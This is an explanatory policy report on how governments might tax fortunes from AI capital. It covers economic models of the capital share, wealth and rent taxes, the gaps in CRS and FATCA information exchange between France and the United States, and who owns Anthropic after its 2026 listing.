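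Eurodad, a European network that campaigns on debt and tax, reports in *UN Tax Convention negotiations* (2026) that formal drafts of all three agreements now exist and that the deadline is about a year away. But Fabricius's *Africa Fights for a Fair Share of Global Tax* (2026) describes fundamental differences as unresolved. One difficult issue is whether countries must renegotiate their existing tax treaties to fit the convention, since the old treaties could otherwise block the new taxing rights. Law360's *Nations Defend UN Tax Pact Requiring Treaty Renegotiations* reports that some states support this requirement. The United States walked out of the talks in February 2025, so even a finished convention may not bind the country where most of the large AI companies are based.

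### How far one state can go alone

Supporters of higher taxes on capital argue from the Scandinavian studies that mobility is small and manageable. Jakobsen and colleagues conclude that governments should worry less about migration than about how the people who stay respond. The first British data fit this view. Even if many billionaires left California, the state would lose little income tax, because they pay only about 0.2% of their wealth in income tax each year.

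Opponents can point to Norway, where a wealth tax increase of a quarter of a percentage point preceded a tenfold rise in departures among the very rich, and to the six Californians who would have owed more than a quarter of the expected revenue. They can add that owners can influence policy without leaving. The French and Californian measures both failed amid warnings about departures, although voters and legislators had other objections too.

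Much of the disagreement arises because the studies cover different groups. An average across the richest 2% of Swedes is a good guide to a broad wealth tax, where no single taxpayer matters much, but not to a tax on a few dozen founders, where one or two decisions can change revenue by a quarter. A tax on AI fortunes would be closer to the Californian case. Its revenue would be uncertain even if the average billionaire rarely moved, so a government would be unwise to fund permanent programmes with it alone.

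The size of the jurisdiction also matters. A Californian can move to Nevada and keep the same country, language and business contacts, whereas a Norwegian has to emigrate. The US federal government faces the least competition for its citizens, and it could tax most of the largest AI fortunes without any other country's agreement. A smaller country has to rely on exit taxes or on continuing to tax former residents, and both require information about people who have left. Governments could get this information by amending the CRS so that banks reported to both the old and new countries of residence for a fixed number of years after a move.

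## Economic models of taxing capital when machines replace labour

Taxing mobile owners matters more when they receive more of a country's income. The capital share is the part of national income that goes to owners of capital rather than to workers. In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel write that it has historically been between 20% and 40% in rich countries. They expect it to approach 100% once machines can do all the work, and think that a progressive worldwide tax on capital would then be almost the only way to keep inequality from becoming extreme.

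### Why the capital share could rise

When machines need workers to run them, each additional machine earns less, because a third hammer is of little use to someone with two hands. Building more machines can eventually reduce their owners' total income. Trammell and Patel compare this to owning water in a desert. The owners of a few oases can charge a lot, but if they all keep digging until the desert is a swamp, the price falls so far that they earn less in total. Robots that can build and run other robots do not face this limit.

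Economists measure the difference with the elasticity of substitution, σ. It is the percentage by which firms increase the number of machines per worker when wages rise by 1% relative to the cost of machines. If σ is constant, then

capital share ÷ labour share = a constant × (capital per worker)^((σ − 1)/σ).

The table starts from a capital share of one-third and applies this formula.

| Elasticity of substitution | Capital share after capital per worker doubles | Capital share after it rises tenfold |
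|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20% | 5% |
| 1 | 33% | 33% |
| 2 | 41% | 61% |
| 5 | 47% | 76% |

*AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) explains that early growth models fixed the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour at 1, which ruled out any gain for capital at labour's expense. Most estimates are below 1. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies and conclude that, in the past, capital accumulation tended to raise wages and limit inequality. They expect AI to push the elasticity above 1.

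Wages need not fall when the capital share rises. In the model of *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), more AI lowers labour's share of income whenever the elasticity is above 1, but it lowers wages only when the elasticity is above about 3. Between those values, wages rise, but owners' incomes rise faster.

Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, separate AI software from the hardware that runs it. As long as some essential tasks require people, those tasks hold back the whole economy, and capital's share of income settles at an ordinary level. Once AI can do every essential task, computing hardware and robots become the scarce input and their share of income approaches 100%. The share going to AI software may surge temporarily, but then shrinks towards zero because software can be copied onto any suitable machine.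 On this view, owners of chips, data centres and robots would hold the lasting fortunes. However, the model leaves market power unspecified, and a company with the only good AI model could charge high prices for much longer.

A higher capital share increases inequality because capital is much more concentrated than earning ability. Trammell and Patel give Gini coefficients of 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and more than 0.9 for listed shares, where 0 means perfect equality and 1 means one person has everything. About half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans is real estate, mostly their own homes, which would gain little from automation.

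### Why it might not rise so far

In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (Economic Forces, 2026), the economist Brian Albrecht accepts that capital's share of income may rise but doubts that it will reach 100%. People add to the stock of capital only while it earns more than they need to cover wear, obsolescence and the wait for their money. The progress that makes AI a good substitute for workers also makes older AI obsolete. If new models make AI hardware lose 30% of its value each year and savers want 3% on top, each additional machine must earn 33% a year, however many already exist. If the return drops below that, accumulation stops, and the capital share might settle at 70% or 80%.

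New work for people could also limit the rise. In *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), the labour share settles at about 40% if no new labour-intensive tasks appear and at about 60% if enough do.

Demand for human company and performance could keep the labour share high even if machines could do everything. In Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), Trammell considers people who get at most 10 units of satisfaction from machine-made goods and at most 1 unit from human work, such as concerts. Their preference for human work is weak, but if each person has one unit of it to buy, its share of spending rises from 9% when there is one unit of machine-made goods per person to 52% at five units and 99% at ten. By then, people have so many machine-made goods that another is worth almost nothing to them.

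Trammell nevertheless thinks that the labour share will probably fall in the long run, partly because going to a concert takes up time that people could spend on machine-made entertainment, which will keep improving. Companies would also use AI to invent new products before people tired of the old ones. He points out that Coca-Cola's original drink fell from more than 50% of American soda sales in 1940 to less than 20% today, as rivals invented alternatives.

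The economist Garett Jones goes further and describes two ways the capital share could fall to zero. Machines might always need people, or they might become so abundant that, like air, they have no price. Marginal Revolution's *The wisdom of Garett Jones* (2026) presents this as a thought experiment, not a prediction. In the second case, consumers would receive the gains through low prices, leaving little profit to tax.

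Some of the gains might also go to skilled workers. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) models an economy in which people produce AI and those whose skills complement it benefit most. In the model, the tax on these workers needed to keep others at their old wage first rises with AI's productivity and then falls. A government could collect that tax through employers' reports, without data on wealth.

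Past measurements of the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour cannot show how far capital's share of income will rise, because they come from a period when machines needed workers. A government therefore has to plan for a capital share anywhere from slightly above today's to almost 100%.

### The case against taxing capital

Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, reject taxing the normal return to capital, the return people require to invest, as long as consumption taxes are sufficient. Taxing this return makes spending later more expensive than spending now. At 5% a year, €100 grows to €432 in 30 years. If the return is taxed at 30% each year, it grows to only €281, so anything the saver buys then effectively costs 54% more. After ten years, the difference is only 15%.

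A constant consumption tax raises the price of spending today and spending in 30 years by the same proportion, so it does not penalise saving. Korinek and Lockwood show that it works like a tax on wages combined with a one-time tax on existing wealth. A 25% tax added to prices is equivalent to a 20% tax on both. They therefore expect consumption taxes to become the main source of revenue as wages lose importance.

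Workers may also bear part of a capital tax. If savers insist on a 5% return after tax, a 30% tax on returns means firms must pay them 7.1%. Firms then use fewer machines, which makes their workers less productive and lowers wages. The Economic Forces essay points out that an international agreement could stop capital from moving to low-tax countries but could not stop people from saving less. Traits that would let capital multiply quickly, such as factories that can be located anywhere, would also make it shrink quickly under a tax.

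Trammell and Patel accept that taxing capital would cause a larger loss in an automated economy than it does today, because less saving would lower the growth rate itself. They would still tax it. They concede that a flat consumption tax could fund equal payments to everyone without discouraging saving, but object that it would let a few people eventually own almost all the capital and hold the power that comes with it.

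Very rich people also spend little of their wealth. If a founder with a €100 million fortune spends €3 million a year, a 25% consumption tax collects €750,000, or 0.75% of the fortune. Korinek and Lockwood find that some tax on the normal return is worthwhile if evasion or administrative limits keep consumption taxes too low. Even a small tax redistributes, and it does little harm to saving.

They also consider an extreme case in which AI systems, or owners who already have everything they want, reinvest nearly all output. The government should then take a fixed share of AI capital every year, which in their simplest model is about 4%, the rate at which people discount the future. The share rises to about 11% if capital grows quickly and people are less willing to postpone consumption.

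### Returns that are rents

A rent is a return above what the investor needed to invest. Suppose an AI company needs a return of at least 8% to build a €1 billion data centre, and the centre earns 20%. Of the €200 million profit, €80 million is the normal return and €120 million is rent. If the government takes half the rent, the company keeps €140 million and would still build the centre.

The choice of tax matters more for a weaker project that earns 10%. The company goes ahead under a 50% tax on rent, which leaves a 9% return, but cancels the project under a 50% tax on all profit, which leaves 5%.

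Korinek and Lockwood suggest that market concentration in AI could generate large rents. In principle, a government could isolate these rents by letting companies deduct investment immediately, giving them no deduction for interest, and sharing their losses. If the government doesn't share losses, gains from luck can look like rent. Suppose investors put €1 billion into each of five AI laboratories, and four become worthless while the fifth is worth €6 billion. The fifth seems to have earned €5 billion in rent, but the five together gained only €1 billion. A 50% tax on the winner's gain alone would turn the total gain into a loss of €1.5 billion, and investors who expected this would not have invested.

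A government that cannot tell rents from normal returns has to tax both at the same rate. Korinek and Lockwood find that the best rate is then higher than it would be without rents, because the part of the tax that falls on rents does no damage. This supports a moderate tax on AI profits but not a very high one.

Such a tax might do little to slow automation. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) models companies that pay a proportional tax on profits. A company that keeps 70% of its profit makes the most money with the same mix of workers and machines as one that keeps all of it. A tax on each robot or automated task would change that mix. This result is about how companies produce, so it does not answer the objection that households would save less.

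### The rate that raises the most revenue

Suppose owners would report €100 of income if there were no tax, and that at a tax rate *t* they report €100 × (1 − *t*)^*e*. The number *e* measures how strongly the reported tax base shrinks when the tax rises. Revenue is

*R* = 100 × *t* × (1 − *t*)^*e*.

Revenue peaks where the gain from a slightly higher rate just offsets the loss from a smaller base. Setting the derivative to zero gives 1 − *t* = *e* × *t*, and therefore

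*t* = 1/(1 + *e*).

| *e* | Revenue-maximising rate | Income still reported, out of €100 | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33% | €44 | €15 |
| 1 | 50% | €50 | €25 |
| 0.5 | 67% | €58 | €38 |

This rate is an upper limit, since any higher rate costs owners more and raises less revenue. The formula includes only the revenue from the tax itself, so the best rate is lower if the tax also reduces wages.

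Korinek and Lockwood derive a rate of the same form for wages, with *e* equal to the responsiveness of working hours multiplied by labour's share of income. If that responsiveness is 0.5 and labour's share falls from 60% to 20%, the revenue-maximising rate rises from 77% to 91%, but even at the higher rate, revenue falls from 46% to 18% of output.

### How bank reports change the rate

Owners can reduce their reported income by hiding it, emigrating, saving less or delaying sales. Information exchange mainly affects hiding. The formula shows how this could strengthen a government's ability to tax capital, as Boas and colleagues suggest.

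Suppose *e* is 1 and hiding accounts for half of it. If information exchange reduces that half by 70%, in line with the fall in Denmark's offshore tax gap, *e* drops to 0.65. The revenue-maximising rate rises from 50% to 61%, and maximum revenue from €25 to €33. If hiding accounts for a tenth of *e*, the rate rises only to 52%.

The calculation assumes that a 70% fall in hidden wealth also makes hiding 70% less responsive to tax rates. The Danish study measured how much wealth people stopped hiding after the new rules, not how much they would hide after a tax rise. The assumption is more plausible for money brought home, which Danish banks now report, than for accounts that stayed abroad, which are easier to move again.

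Information exchange also weakens one of Trammell and Patel's objections to national capital taxes. They expect automation to make capital more mobile, because robot factories would not need a skilled local workforce and owners could quickly redirect new investment. If capital earned 5% a year and owners put all new investment in a low-tax country, that country would have twice as much capital as the high-tax one after about a decade. If capital earned 100% a year, this would take no more than a year.

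This is a serious problem for a tax levied where the machines are located. A residence-based tax depends on where the owner lives, so a French resident owes the same tax on a robot factory in Texas as on one in Lyon. To collect it, France needs to know about the Texas factory, and automatic exchange of information reveals it only if the owner holds her stake through an account that a foreign institution reports to France.

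Information exchange does not stop people from saving less when capital is taxed. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* cites estimates that investment falls by about 0.5–1% when the cost of using capital rises by 1%.

### Gains that owners never realise

Taxing gains only at sale lets the untaxed money keep growing. Suppose shares gain 7% a year for 30 years and the tax rate on gains is 25%. An owner who pays the tax every year ends up with 4.6 times the original investment, while an owner who pays only at the end has 6.0 times the original investment. The second owner does as well as if gains had been taxed every year at about 12%.

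Owners can spend without selling by borrowing against their shares. To spend €3 million, the founder whose shares rose from €10 million to €100 million would have to sell shares worth €3.9 million and pay €0.9 million in tax. If she instead borrows the €3 million, she owes no tax, because a loan is not income.

She can do this for many years. If the shares grow by 7% a year and she borrows €3 million a year at 4%, after ten years she has shares worth €197 million and a debt of €36 million. She has spent €30 million and paid no income tax on her gains. In the United States, heirs can sell inherited shares without paying income tax on the gains made during the founder's lifetime. The risk of borrowing is that a fall in the share price can force her to sell.

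A legislature could treat borrowing against shares as a sale, tax gains at death, or tax them every year. Treating borrowing as a sale would mean lenders had to report such loans, which the CRS does not require of banks, and taxing gains every year would require yearly valuations.

Trammell and Patel favour taxing large inheritances because this probably reduces saving less than taxing people while they are alive. About half of what people leave behind is money they had expected to spend during a longer life. An inheritance tax also requires valuing wealth only once per generation.

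### What each tax needs to know about owners

| Tax | What the authority must know about owners | What automatic exchange provides | Main weakness for AI capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dividends and realised gains | Who received dividends or sold, and the purchase price | Dividends and sale proceeds, but not the purchase price | Owners can postpone both |
| Annual wealth tax | Everything that people above the threshold own and owe | Balances of financial accounts | Private companies are hard to value |
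| 2% minimum tax on billionaires | The same for a few thousand people, plus the tax they already pay | Balances of financial accounts | A few departures can change revenue a lot |
| Corporate tax at source | Nothing | Not needed | Companies can shift profits |
| Taxes on AI use | Nothing | Not needed | Users may pay through higher prices |
| Public shareholdings | Nothing about the other owners | Not needed | Investors may fear a repeat |

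A wealth tax can reach a founder who borrows instead of selling shares, because it does not depend on a sale. But it takes a larger fraction of low returns than of high ones. A 2% wealth tax takes half of a 4% return and a fifth of a 10% return, whereas the argument about rents supports taxing high returns more heavily. However, share prices already include some of the rent, because investors pay more for a company they expect to earn rents. The founder received that rent as an unrealised gain, and a wealth tax collects a little of it each year.

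The minimum tax that Zucman proposed to the G20 would work as a top-up. Someone with €2 billion would have to pay at least €40 million a year. If she had already paid €10 million in income tax, she would owe another €30 million, and if she had paid €50 million, she would owe nothing more. Zucman estimated in 2024 that the tax would apply to about 3,000 people worldwide. Officials could value that many fortunes individually, but not those of the millions of people who might owe a broad wealth tax.

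Corporate tax requires no information about shareholders, but it redistributes less precisely because it takes the same percentage from a founder and a pension fund. It is important for countries that own little AI capital. Growiec and colleagues point out that when foreigners own a country's AI capital, the income leaves the country. Even perfect information about its residents' wealth would not help that country's government, because the owners live elsewhere. The government could instead tax the profits companies earn on its territory, within the limits of the corporate minimum tax, or tax the use of AI.

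One way to tax AI use is by the token, the short piece of text that a language model reads or writes. Providers already count tokens to bill customers. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) proposes such a tax for a period in which wages shrink but people still do most of the consuming. Korinek and Lockwood would charge it only to final consumers, through existing sales taxes, because a tax on business use would discourage productive investment. Growiec and colleagues expect a token tax to reduce inequality at first, perhaps by more than a general capital tax because ownership of AI is so concentrated, but they expect the effect to fade as software's share of income shrinks. In *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (2026), they find that taxing AI rather than ordinary capital becomes worthwhile when office workers begin to consider manual jobs.

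Some governments prefer to tax what they can easily measure. According to *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026), Virginia has approved what appears to be the first American tax tied directly to data centres' electricity use. Meters record electricity accurately, but officials cannot easily separate AI from other computing, and companies can avoid the tax by building in another state. Growiec and colleagues describe a proposal to sell companies tradable permits before they build computing capacity or robots, which would make the charge harder to evade. Neither scheme requires officials to know who owns the company.

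With public shareholdings, the government itself becomes an owner. In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a one-time 50% tax on the stock of the largest American AI companies, paid in shares to a public fund (*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, Office of Sen. Sanders). The tax would apply to AI companies with more than $200 million in annual sales (*Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders*, Roll Call, 2026). If a company issued as many new shares to the fund as it already had, the fund would own half of it. Every existing owner's percentage stake would halve, including that of anyone hidden behind a shell company.

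Korinek and Lockwood favour broad public ownership as insurance, since the public gains if AI profits turn out to be huge, without the government having to predict them. Growiec and colleagues add that, of the policies they compare, only universal basic capital, which gives everyone a claim on capital income, changes who owns capital. People must not be able to sell their claims, or ownership would become concentrated again. If a public fund took half the shares instead of buying them at the market price, founders and investors who feared a repeat would invest less.

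According to Roll Call, the Sanders bill was unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress. Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027, but the bill would still need President Trump's signature.

### What concealment costs, compared with a tax on visible fortunes

Suppose that 7% of households' financial wealth is offshore, owners do not declare 90% of it, it earns 4% a year, and the tax on that income is 30%. The lost tax each year, as a share of all household financial wealth, is

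7% × 90% × 4% × 30% ≈ 0.08%.

If $13 trillion of offshore wealth is 7% of the total, the world's households have about $186 trillion in financial wealth. The lost tax is then about $140 billion a year. Closing 70% of the gap would recover about $98 billion a year, or about 0.05% of household financial wealth.

These figures are probably too high. The 90% comes from 2007–2008, before many owners began to declare their accounts. Boas and colleagues' Danish estimates imply that only about 39% of the wealth people held directly abroad would have stayed hidden without automatic exchange. With that share, closing 70% of the gap would recover about 0.02% of household financial wealth. But the calculation leaves out capital gains and unpaid inheritance tax.

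A 2% annual tax on visible fortunes would raise about $98 billion, or 0.05% of households' financial wealth, if those fortunes made up only 2.6% of that wealth, or about $4.9 trillion. Boll and colleagues estimate that a 5% tax on Californian billionaires would raise $104 billion, which implies that they have about $2.1 trillion of taxable wealth, more than two-fifths of the $4.9 trillion. Zucman estimated that his worldwide minimum tax would raise $200–250 billion a year, at least twice the $98 billion.

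The $98 billion comes from enforcing existing law, while the minimum tax needs new legislation in many countries and would raise less if owners emigrated or undervalued their companies. Still, the comparison suggests that concealment is the smaller obstacle to taxing large AI fortunes. A complete report on the founder's shares would raise nothing by itself, but a 2% tax on her €100 million would raise €2 million a year.

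Information about wealth becomes more valuable once a country has a wealth tax, because people who hide wealth then evade that tax as well as the tax on the income from it. If a country taxed all household financial wealth at 2% a year in addition to taxing the income from it at 30%, the same concealment would reduce tax revenue by 0.20% of that wealth a year instead of 0.08%. Closing 70% of this gap would recover 0.14% of that wealth a year.

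## Company filings: who owns AI companies and who can see it

A government that wants to tax the owners of AI capital first has to know who they are. Part of this information is public, because a US company that sells shares on the stock market must publish a prospectus listing the stakes of its directors, senior officers and anyone who owns more than 5% of the company. Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, filed the first public version of its prospectus on 26 October 2026 and joined the Nasdaq on 19 November.

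### Who owns Anthropic

Anthropic's largest owners are Amazon, with 14.6% of the shares, and Google, with 13.4%, according to the final prospectus as reported in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026). These stakes imply a total of about 13.2 billion shares, which can be used to convert the other disclosed holdings into percentages. The founders' figures come from the first filing, as reported in *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

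| Owner | Share of the company | Value at the $83 offer price |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 14.6% | $161 billion |
| Google | 13.4% | $147 billion |
| Seven co-founders | about 13% | $140 billion |
| Buyers in the public offering | about 7% | $81 billion |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, which gives money away | about 6% | $70 billion |
| Nvidia, Microsoft and four other suppliers, through a private sale at the time of the listing | about 1.5% | $16 billion |
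| Everyone else | about 44% | $485 billion |

These percentages are approximate. They assume that the Public Benefit Fund's shares count towards the total and leave out 147 million extra shares that Anthropic (2026) sold when the offering closed.

"Everyone else" includes staff, venture capital firms, mutual funds and sovereign funds, plus any stakes the suppliers had bought earlier. The prospectus table lists owners below 5% only if they are directors or officers. It omits even Benjamin Mann, who has been with Anthropic since its founding.

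Anthropic's staff probably own a large part of the company. Lichtenberg values Anthropic at $1.5 trillion, but 13.2 billion shares at $83 each come to only $1.1 trillion. The higher figure appears to include shares that do not exist yet. Amazon could get about 1.5 billion of these by converting its loans to Anthropic, and most of the remaining 3.4 billion or so are probably options and stock awards for staff. The US tax authority treats most stock awards as wages when staff receive the shares, and the employer must withhold tax. This makes stock awards one of the easiest forms of AI capital to tax, at least at that moment.

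The people who control Anthropic do not have the largest claims on its profits. Amazon, Google and the other suppliers hold shares without votes. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company owned by the seven co-founders holds a single special share with 50.1% of the votes on general matters and no right to profits. Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026) explains that this vote fills three of the seven board seats, and a trust whose trustees have no financial stake fills the other four.

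An ownership register with the usual 25% threshold would reveal little about such a company. Amazon would own only 23.6% even if it converted all its loans, and if the co-founders share their special company equally, each owns a seventh of it. For listed AI companies, stock market disclosure rules reveal far more than a register.

Amazon and Google also earn money by renting computing capacity to Anthropic. Anthropic has committed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036 and about $121 billion with Google by July 2033, according to Lichtenberg. About 44% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from sales through the cloud companies' marketplaces, on which those companies keep a fee. Part of the return on AI therefore goes to the owners of data centres and chips, as the economic models predict.

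### The people behind the companies and funds

Amazon and Google are also publicly listed, so identifying the people behind their stakes in Anthropic requires reading those companies' filings as well. Jeff Bezos owned roughly 8% of Amazon in 2025, which gave him an indirect stake in Anthropic worth about $13 billion at the offer price, compared with about $20 billion for each co-founder. Most of Amazon's other shareholders own too little to be named in the filings.

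Nvidia, which designs most of the chips that AI companies use, is owned much like other large listed companies. Its founder, Jensen Huang, owned less than 4% in 2025, while the fund managers Vanguard and BlackRock together held about a sixth. Large managers must report their US-listed shares every quarter, but they do not name their clients. Many of those clients are savers with index funds or pension plans. Many countries tax a pension when it pays out rather than taxing the fund's returns as they arise, so the returns on a large part of AI capital are, by design, not yet taxed.

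The investors behind venture capital funds are harder to identify. Allocations, a company that helps investors set up private funds, lists Sequoia, Altimeter, Dragoneer and Greenoaks as joint leaders of Anthropic's last private funding round. According to Lichtenberg, in May and June 2026 investors bought preferred shares equivalent to about 776 million ordinary shares, about 6% of the company. The announcements name the firms but not the families, universities, pension funds and foreign investors whose money they manage.

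The fund knows who these investors are, but whether a foreign tax authority finds out depends on where the fund is. The CRS treats a stake in most private investment funds as a financial account, so a fund in the Cayman Islands has to report a French investor and the value of her stake. A fund in Delaware falls under FATCA instead, and the French tax authority learns at most about her income from American sources.

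OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has disclosed less. When it reorganised in October 2025, it announced that its non-profit foundation owned about 26%, Microsoft about 27%, and staff and other investors the remaining 47%. A private company does not have to update such figures or say who is in the last group. Microsoft is also OpenAI's largest supplier of computing power. Cape Fear Advisors calculate in *Anthropic, Adding It Up* that Microsoft received about 81% of what OpenAI spent on delivering its services.

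### Five ways for a French resident to own the same shares

Public filings list the largest owners, but a tax authority also needs to know about investors too small to appear in them. Suppose a French resident bought shares in an American AI company for $4 million, and they are now worth $10 million. The company pays no dividends. If he sells and France taxes the gain at 30%, he owes $1.8 million. French law requires him to declare any foreign account, as Rivière Avocats' *Déclarations d'impôts* (2022) explains, but suppose he does not. What the French tax authority learns then depends on where and how he holds the shares.

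| How he holds the shares | Who reports to France | What France learns while he holds them | What France learns when he sells |
|---|---|---|---|
| In his own name at a Swiss bank | The bank, through the Swiss tax authority | His name and the $10 million balance | Sale proceeds of $10 million |
| In his own name at a US broker | Nobody, unless the account receives American income | Nothing | Nothing |
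| Through a Delaware company with a US account | Nobody | Nothing | Nothing |
| Through a British Virgin Islands company at a Singapore bank | The bank, through Singapore's tax authority | His name, the company's name and the $10 million balance | Sale proceeds of $10 million |
| As tokens in his own wallet | Nobody | At most, that he moved tokens out of an exchange | Nothing, unless he sells through an exchange that reports |

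The CRS handles the Swiss account best. France would still need the purchase price to calculate the gain, but an undeclared $10 million sale is a strong reason to ask for it. The yearly balance is useful mainly as a sign that a large gain may be coming, because France's wealth tax no longer covers shares.

France should receive almost the same information from the Singapore account, provided the bank classifies the company as passive and no trust company has taken over the duty to report.

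The Crypto-Asset Reporting Framework (CARF) covers his tokens only while they are on an exchange.

### What the American broker has to report

The two American accounts come under the *Agreement to Improve International Tax Compliance and to Implement FATCA*, which the United States and France signed in November 2013. It lists what each country must send, and the two lists are very different.

An account at a US broker is reportable to France only if its holder is resident in France and it receives income from American sources that US law already requires the broker to report. Shares that pay no dividends produce no such income, and a foreigner's gain from selling shares generally does not count as American income. An account that holds only the AI company's shares is therefore outside the agreement. A savings account is covered once it earns more than $10 of interest in a year. If the same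 man had a few hundred dollars in an American savings account, France could learn about that account but not about the $10 million in shares.

Now suppose he holds shares in a chip maker that pays dividends of 0.1% of its share price a year. The broker has to report the account, and France receives his name, his address, his date of birth or tax number, the account number and the $10,000 in dividends, but not the balance. An official who assumed an ordinary dividend of 2% would guess that the account held $500,000. If he then sold everything, France would not learn of the sale from the report, because the agreement does not require the United States to send sale proceeds. The United States generally does not tax foreigners on such gains, so he would pay no tax on the gain unless he declared the sale himself.

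The agreement requires much more of France. If an American held the same $10 million at a bank in Paris, France would have to report the balance, any dividends and interest, and the sale proceeds to the United States. It would have to do so even if the American held the account through a company in the British Virgin Islands, because French banks must identify the Americans who control such companies.

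### The Delaware company

The agreement does not give American brokers a matching duty. An account held by a company is reportable to France only if the company certifies that it is itself resident in France for tax purposes. A Delaware company has no reason to do so. The broker may know that a Frenchman owns the company, but this information stays in the broker's files.

The US tax authority may also know his name. He would probably use a limited liability company, because an ordinary corporation would owe US corporate tax on the gain. A limited liability company whose only owner is a foreigner has to file a form with the US tax authority about its dealings with him. France could request that form, but would first need a reason to suspect him.

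The federal ownership register would not help either, because it now covers only foreign companies, as Morrison Foerster explains. This investor would have to give his name if he registered a British Virgin Islands company in Delaware, but he avoids this by setting up a new company in Delaware.

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, has criticised these rules. It visited the United States in March 2026 (FATF, 2026). *FATF US evaluation 2026* (Pycraft, 2026) reports that the FATF gave the country a "Low" rating for ownership transparency and placed it under enhanced follow-up. Pycraft adds that a separate request to the National Archives would allow officials to dispose of the ownership reports that companies had already filed.

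### Why France gets less than it sends

The French and American governments knew from the start that the exchange was unequal. An impact study for the French Sénat warned that the United States would not be able to supply account balances immediately. In the agreement, the United States made a general promise to work towards equal exchange, and in the U.S. Treasury's *Statement of Intent* it promised to send balances once American law allowed it. The two countries were supposed to consult by the end of 2016 on amendments to reflect their progress. In April 2026, Godar and Vergara still described the American side of the exchange as limited.

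The data that did arrive also had problems. In August 2018, the French government told a member of parliament that it had received files for every year since the agreement took effect, but that errors, especially in identifying taxpayers, made them harder to use. Its reply, published in the Assemblée nationale's *Application de l'accord FATCA entre la France et les États-Unis*, added that other partners of the United States had reportedly found the same errors. The Assemblée nationale's *Réciprocité de transmission d'informations dans le cadre de FATCA* (2022) described the exchange as working but open to improvement. Much of that reply concerned French people who are American citizens only because they were born in the United States and who struggle to keep a bank account in France.

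France has little leverage. If a French bank fails to correct serious errors within 18 months, the agreement requires the United States to treat the bank as a non-participant, which exposes it to a 30% tax on payments from America. French officials can only ask their American counterparts to apply US law to a US broker that fails to report. France could end the agreement with a year's notice, but French banks would then face the 30% tax or have to deal with the US tax authority directly.

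Some French politicians have nevertheless wanted to retaliate. In October 2024 the National Assembly adopted *Amendement n° I-3116* (Tanguy, 2024), a budget amendment by a member of the far-right Rassemblement National. It would have let French banks report to the United States only if France received the information that the agreement requires. A few weeks later the Assembly rejected the whole revenue part of that budget. Even if the amendment had become law and the United States had complied fully, France would not have received balances or sale proceeds, because the agreement does not require them.

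### Two owners with nothing to hide

A foreign tax authority might never learn about the French investor's $10 million, whereas newspapers report an Anthropic co-founder's $20 billion. The first filing listed each co-founder's holding to within ten shares, including shares in trusts, and the US tax authority can find these holdings without help from abroad.

But a co-founder owes no income tax on the gain until he or she sells. If one of them sold all 240 million shares at $83, the federal tax would be about $4.7 billion, assuming the shares had cost almost nothing. So far the founders have sold very little. The first filing listed all seven as sellers, but Anthropic (2026) reported that existing owners would sell a total of 23.6 million shares. Those shares were worth about $2 billion and made up less than 0.2% of the company, while the offering valued the existing owners' remaining shares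 at hundreds of billions. Many owners will presumably sell more in later years.

Some of these gains may never be taxable. The co-founders have promised to give away most of their wealth, and an American who gives shares to charity usually owes no tax on the gain. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, had already moved 4.6 million shares, worth about $380 million at the offer price, into charitable accounts. Founders who do this no longer own the money, but they, rather than the legislature, decide what it is for.

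Large companies postpone tax on their stakes in the same way. Between January and September 2026, Amazon recorded a $62.9 billion rise in the value of its private investments, mostly from Anthropic, but it owes ordinary corporate tax on such gains only when it sells. Amazon converted some of its loans into shares at about $2.09 each, according to Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026). At $83 a share, about 97% of the value of those shares is untaxed gain.

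Sovereign funds, which invest on behalf of governments, are a different case. At least one of them, Singapore's GIC, took part in Anthropic's private funding rounds. Section 892 of the US tax code exempts foreign governments, including their sovereign funds, from tax on certain income from passive American investments (Bramwell, 2026, *Treasury, IRS Provide Section 892 Tax Relief for Sovereign Investors*). The exemption generally does not cover income from running a business.

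The Treasury proposed new rules on this exemption in 2025. Cohn (2026) reports in *IRS eases proposed sovereign wealth fund tax rules* that the Treasury delayed them in June 2026 and protected some existing investments from them.

The section 892 exemption is worth most on shares that pay dividends. If a chip maker pays a 1% annual dividend, a sovereign fund with $10 billion of its shares receives $100 million a year and owes no US tax on it. A private investor from a country without a US tax treaty would owe $30 million on the same dividends. On shares that pay no dividends, the exemption makes almost no difference, because the United States does not generally tax foreign investors' gains on shares. The private investor may owe tax at home when he sells, but any home tax on the fund would go to the government that owns it.

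Better information would not raise more tax from the fund, and there may be no reason to want it to, since the fund's profits already belong to a government that can spend them on its citizens. For a small country without AI companies, a sovereign fund may be a more dependable way to share in the returns from AI than any tax it could levy. But the country needs money to invest first, and the benefits reach only its citizens.

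### How much of AI capital the regime could reach

Exchange of information between countries is useful only when a person in one country owns AI capital through another. Anthropic's co-founders and its Public Benefit Fund together hold about 19% of the company's shares, and these holdings can be seen without it. Nobody publishes how much of the other 81% belongs to households outside the United States, directly, through funds or through their shares in Amazon and Google. If those households held a fifth of it, they would own about 16% of the company, and if they held two-fifths, about 32%.

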